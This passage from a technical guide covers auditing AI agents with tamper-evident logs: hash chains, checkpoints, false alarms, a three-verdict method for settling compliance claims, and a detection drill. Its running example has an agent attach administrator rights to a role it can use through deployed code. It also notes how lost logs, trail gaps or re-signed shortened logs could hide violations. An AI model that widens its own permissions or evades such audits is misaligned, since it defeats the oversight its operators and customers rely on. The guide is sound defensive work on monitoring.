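If the operator has kept old checkpoints, the checker can quickly find the earliest altered entry, because checkpoints from before that entry still match and later ones don't. One checkpoint a minute for 183 days adds up to about 263,500, and a checker who keeps halving the range needs at most 19 comparisons to find the minute when that entry was logged. The comparisons don't show when the entry was altered. To estimate that, the checker can use backups to find the latest version that still verifies, as Microsoft's *Recover ledger database after tampering*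 describes. The edit happened after that backup and before the next one.

### Why sound logs raise false alarms

A schema change can make every old entry fail verification. The documentation of waxseal, an open-source logging package, describes this happening to an unnamed production system that began hashing more fields without marking which entries used the old list. This is the developer's own account, but the error is easy to make. If the operator adds a column to a database, the old rows get an empty value in it, and a checker that includes the new column computes hashes that don't match the recorded ones.

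A version label in each entry, like the one on a caller context hash, tells the checker which fields to hash:

```python
import hashlib
import json

FIELDS = {
    "v1": ["version", "sequence", "tool", "policy"],
    "v2": ["version", "sequence", "tool", "policy", "ticket"],
}

def entry_hash(row, version):
    entry = {name: row[name] for name in FIELDS[version]}
    text = json.dumps(entry, sort_keys=True, separators=(",", ":"))
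    return hashlib.sha256(text.encode("utf-8")).hexdigest()

row = {"version": "v1", "sequence": 118,
       "tool": "attach_role_policy", "policy": "AdministratorAccess"}
saved = entry_hash(row, "v1")

row["ticket"] = None  # the database gains a column
print(entry_hash(row, "v2") == saved)
print(entry_hash(row, row["version"]) == saved)
```

The program prints `False` and then `True`. The label prevents the false alarm but leaves a small weakness. The old hash doesn't cover the new column, so someone could write a ticket number into the row for call 118 and the hash would still match. The checker should therefore report any old row that has a value in a newer column.

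Waxseal computes the label from a description of the schema, so a developer can't change the fields without changing the label. If its checker finds an unknown label, it reports the entry as "unverifiable" instead of altered. That is right when an old checker reads a new log. But judging by waxseal's published flow chart, the checker would also report "unverifiable" if an intruder edited an entry and gave it an invented label. The operator should keep a list of every label it has used and treat any other label as suspicious.

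Replacing a key can also look like tampering. In bernstein, one secret key protects the whole chain, so old entries fail verification if the checker uses the new key. According to its guide, operators should verify and archive the old chain, keep its key, and start a new chain whose first entry has 64 zeros in place of a previous hash. A reader who receives only the new chain can't tell whether the key was replaced or earlier entries were deleted. It would be better if the first entry contained the old chain's last hash and entry count, and the reason for the change.

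The same kind of opening entry helps after a crash, when the recorder may not have had time to close the old chain. A crash can also leave a partial line at the end of the file. Bernstein usefully reports this separately from a wrong hash, but an intruder could cut a line short to imitate a crash. The machine's restart record can help show whether a crash happened.

Some apparent breaks in a log's chain disappear if the checker waits. After a delivery problem, AWS may deliver CloudTrail's digest files out of order, so their chain can look broken until the missing files arrive. Customers can look up the latest delivery error to see whether this is happening.

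Two programs that write to a chain at the same time can fork it. In Marques's system, both could read the same latest entry and use its hash as the previous hash, and the checker flagged whichever entry came second. A lock prevents this by making reading the last entry and adding the next one a single step. Marques instead gave each agent its own chain, which also stops one customer's deleted row from breaking another customer's chain. With many chains, the outside checkpoint must cover a list of all the chains, or someone could delete a whole chain unnoticed.

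Timestamp differences can cause false alarms when a checker compares two logs. The gateway saved its entry for call 118 at 14:32:07.412, while CloudTrail recorded 14:32:07, so the cloud service appears to have acted before the gateway asked it to. The order looks wrong because CloudTrail records only whole seconds. AWS also takes the time from the machine that handled the request, whose clock may differ slightly from the gateway's. The checker should allow for a difference of a few seconds.

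### Deciding what would settle a claim

The routine gives an investigator a log that matches its checkpoint and a list of unexplained differences. It doesn't answer a customer who asks whether a person really approved every external email. For such questions, Zhao proposes fixing four things before anyone reads a record:

- the policy and its version;
- the actions and the period that the claim covers;
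- the records that would settle it, and who writes each of them;
- the rule for reaching a verdict.

The claim "Our agent is safe" fails because it specifies none of these. Zhao takes the idea from assurance work, where an auditor must check whether the criteria are suitable and the evidence obtainable before accepting a job. Setting the rule early also keeps the operator from choosing a favorable period after seeing the results.

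An auditor can reach one of three verdicts on a claim that every action met a policy. The claim is contradicted if the records establish that at least one action broke the policy. It is supported if they show that the log captured every action in scope and that each one complied. Otherwise it is undecidable, and the auditor names the missing record.

Zhao applies this to the invented firm that says a person approves every external email. The checkable version of this claim covers emails with attachments that the agent sent outside the firm in March 2026. Before each email is sent, the policy requires a signed-in person to approve a grant that specifies the recipient and the attachment's hash. The auditor asks for the agent's own log, the authorization server's log of grants and the mail gateway's log of deliveries.

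This version is narrower than the original statement because it leaves out emails without attachments and allows one approval to cover a batch of documents. An operator could narrow a claim until it is true but useless, so a buyer should compare the checkable version with the advertisement.

| State of the evidence | What the auditor has | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Configuration only | The agent may email any domain, and its settings include an approval step | Undecidable, because settings contain no emails |
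| Three matching records | Approval at 10:02:11, the agent's entry at 10:02:14 and delivery at 10:02:15, with the same recipient and attachment | This email complied; the claim depends on the others |
| A click without a grant | A confirmation in the agent's chat window and a delivery, but no grant in the server's complete log | Contradicted |
| A lost record | An email without a grant reference, and no server log for that hour | Undecidable for this email |
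| An extra email | A valid signed log with three emails, and a gateway log with four | Undecidable for the fourth email |

The lost record is the most awkward case. The firm lost an hour of the server's log while moving its storage, so the grant may have existed, and Zhao considers it an error to report a violation. The auditor should report the loss as a separate failing. This is logically sound, but an operator with something to hide does better by losing a log than by handing it over. A contract should therefore specify what happens when the operator has lost the records needed to decide a claim.

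Zhao made up the case as a teaching example, ran no agent and hasn't tested the method. The method still seems useful, mostly because it makes people write down what they would accept as proof.

### Why refuting a claim takes less evidence

Zhao also proves that refuting such a claim takes less evidence than supporting it. The proofs concern sound rules, which never return "supported" for a false claim or "contradicted" for a true one. Because a rule's verdict depends only on the records, a sound rule must return "undecidable" when the records fit both a month in which the claim is true and one in which it is false.

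To refute the claim that the agent sent no email without approval, an auditor needs a record of one email it sent and a complete log of grants, none of which covers that email. Together, these records prove that the email went out without approval, so the claim is false regardless of what happened to the other emails, even if half their records are missing.

To support a claim that no violation occurred, the auditor has to rule out violations that nobody recorded. If the agent could have sent an unapproved email without changing any independent record, no sound rule can return "supported", however well the agent's own log is protected. The same reasoning applies to approvals that only the agent recorded.

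The proofs rest on several assumptions:

- The audited party may omit actions but never records one that didn't happen.
- Independent writers record accurately what passes through them, and the audited party can't alter or forge their records.
- An approval recorded for a signed-in account came from the account's owner.

The assumption that nobody invents actions seems reasonable for an operator, which rarely gains by making up its own violations. The assumption is less safe if an intruder controls the harness, since *Hearsay* showed how easily a modified harness can add false entries. The assumption about accounts fails whenever someone steals a session.

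In a dispute with a customer, the biggest problem is whether the log writers are independent of the audited party. Zhao treats the agent and the team that runs it as the audited party, and other teams at the same firm run the authorization server and the mail gateway. That separation may satisfy the firm's own auditors. But for a customer suing the firm, the audited party is the whole firm, which owns all three logs. The customer would need a record from someone else, such as an outside mail provider.

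Even then, the auditor needs evidence that no email could take another route.

### Whether the agent widened its own permissions

The operator in the running example might tell customers that "this agent never widened its own permissions". Using Zhao's method, the customer and the operator could agree on the following before anyone opens a log:

| Element | Entry |
|---|---|
| Policy | Version 1: no call by the agent may add permissions to any identity it can use, whether it takes on the role or runs code under it |
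| Scope | All calls by deploy-agent-3 in the company's AWS account, 1 to 31 October 2026 |
| Records and writers | CloudTrail events and digests (AWS); a list of roles and their policies on 1 October (exported from AWS by the auditor); the gateway log (the operator) |
| Decision rule | Contradicted by one such call; supported if the CloudTrail record is complete and no change in it widens what the agent can do; otherwise undecidable |

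The verdict depends heavily on what "its own" means. The agent attached the administrator policy to `release-runner`, while the permissions of its own role, `deploy-agent`, stayed the same. If "its own" covered only `deploy-agent`, call 118 wouldn't contradict the claim, and the operator could truthfully repeat it the next day. But if the agent can deploy code that runs as `release-runner`, it can use the administrator rights through that code. A customer should therefore insist on the wider definition, which also covers roles the agent can use through code it deploys.

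Under that definition, the CloudTrail event for call 118 contradicts the claim. It contains the agent's session, the role and the policy, and no error code. The list from 1 October and later events show that the role didn't have these rights before. Unlike in the email case, the auditor doesn't need a complete log of approvals, because the violation is the call itself, not a missing approval. The claim would be false even if someone had approved the call, since the operator said "never" and not "never without permission".

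Suppose a customer asks about September, and CloudTrail contains no such call. According to AWS's *Understanding CloudTrail events*, a trail records management events, including IAM changes, by default. The operator doesn't control AWS, so CloudTrail is much better evidence than the gateway log.

Supporting the claim still requires an unbroken series of digests for September. If someone turned the trail off for eight days, the auditor cannot decide the claim for those days. Comparing the role's policies before and after the gap would reveal a lasting change, but the agent could have attached a policy, used it and removed it during the gap. The auditor must also trace indirect changes, such as a template that makes CloudFormation edit a role, and calls made with any credentials the agent created.

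An auditor may be able to rule out unrecorded violations during a gap in the log without a record of every call. Zhao says that an independent record is one way to do this, so there may be others. For example, if the agent had no permission to change IAM, directly or through another service, at any point in the gap, AWS would have refused any attempt. The auditor would need reliable evidence of the agent's permissions for the whole gap, not just for its first and last day.

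A claim with "never" in it also covers the agent's first day, which may be earlier than the first CloudTrail file, so an honest operator would say what date the claim starts from.

### A drill

An operator can test these checks by planting problems and measuring which ones its staff and programs find. Someone outside the response team should choose the problems, record when each one begins, and deposit a hash of the list with an outside party, so that nobody can change the list unnoticed. Planted edits and deletions should go in a copy of the log that the normal checker reads, never in the real log. A test gateway and a test cloud account can produce the omissions and the IAM calls.

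The times below are for a checker that runs every 15 minutes, as bernstein's guide suggests, and compares the log with an outside checkpoint each time.

| What to plant | What should detect it | Expected time |
|---|---|---|
| An edited entry, with later hashes unchanged | The hash check | Up to 15 minutes |
| An edited entry, with the whole chain recomputed | The outside checkpoint | Up to 15 minutes |
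| The last ten entries deleted | The count in the checkpoint | Up to 15 minutes |
| A call that the recorder omits | The comparison with CloudTrail | About 5 minutes |
| The administrator policy attached to a role that no program can use, bypassing the gateway | The rule for administrator rights | About 5 minutes |
| The policies of 300 roles read in one session | The weekly list of unusual sessions | Up to 7 days |
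| A new key, a restart and a new field | Nothing should report tampering | None |

The last row measures false alarms. Without it, a checker that raised an alarm after every restart would get a perfect score.

Repeating simple tampering tests hundreds of times is of little use. *AuditWeave* (2026) reports 500 trials each of edited, reordered, deleted and inserted entries, and its checker found all 2,000. That result follows from how a hash chain works, so it mainly confirms that the software has no obvious bug. Repetition is more useful where detection depends on a threshold or a person. If staff notice all 20 planted IAM calls, their true detection rate could still be as low as 86% at the 95% confidence level. Showing a rate of at least 95% with the same confidence takes 59 successes in a row.

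The operator should measure the time from planting to the alert separately from the time from the alert to the correct explanation, because the two can be very different. Let's Encrypt's *Oak 2022*, an incident report on another public certificate log, describes a data repair that finished on 10 December 2021 and left some entries with wrong timestamps. Nobody raised the problem until 22 March 2022, 102 days later, and the team then found the cause within 24 hours. A routine check of timestamps might have revealed the problem three months earlier, while faster investigation would have saved at most a day.

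The drill should also test the conclusions people draw. Zhao suggests starting with known violations and complete records, then removing fields or whole records, or re-signing a shortened log. The organisers would count correct verdicts, correct answers of "undecidable" and false accusations, and time each check. For the claim about permissions, one auditor could receive the full CloudTrail record and another only the gateway log, shortened and re-signed without call 118. The first auditor should answer "contradicted" and the second "undecidable". If the second answers "supported", they have mistaken a valid signature for proof that the log is complete.

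During the drill, staff should treat every alert as real until the person with the list confirms that it was planted. Otherwise, an intruder who knows the date could attack during the drill, and staff might dismiss the resulting alerts as planted.
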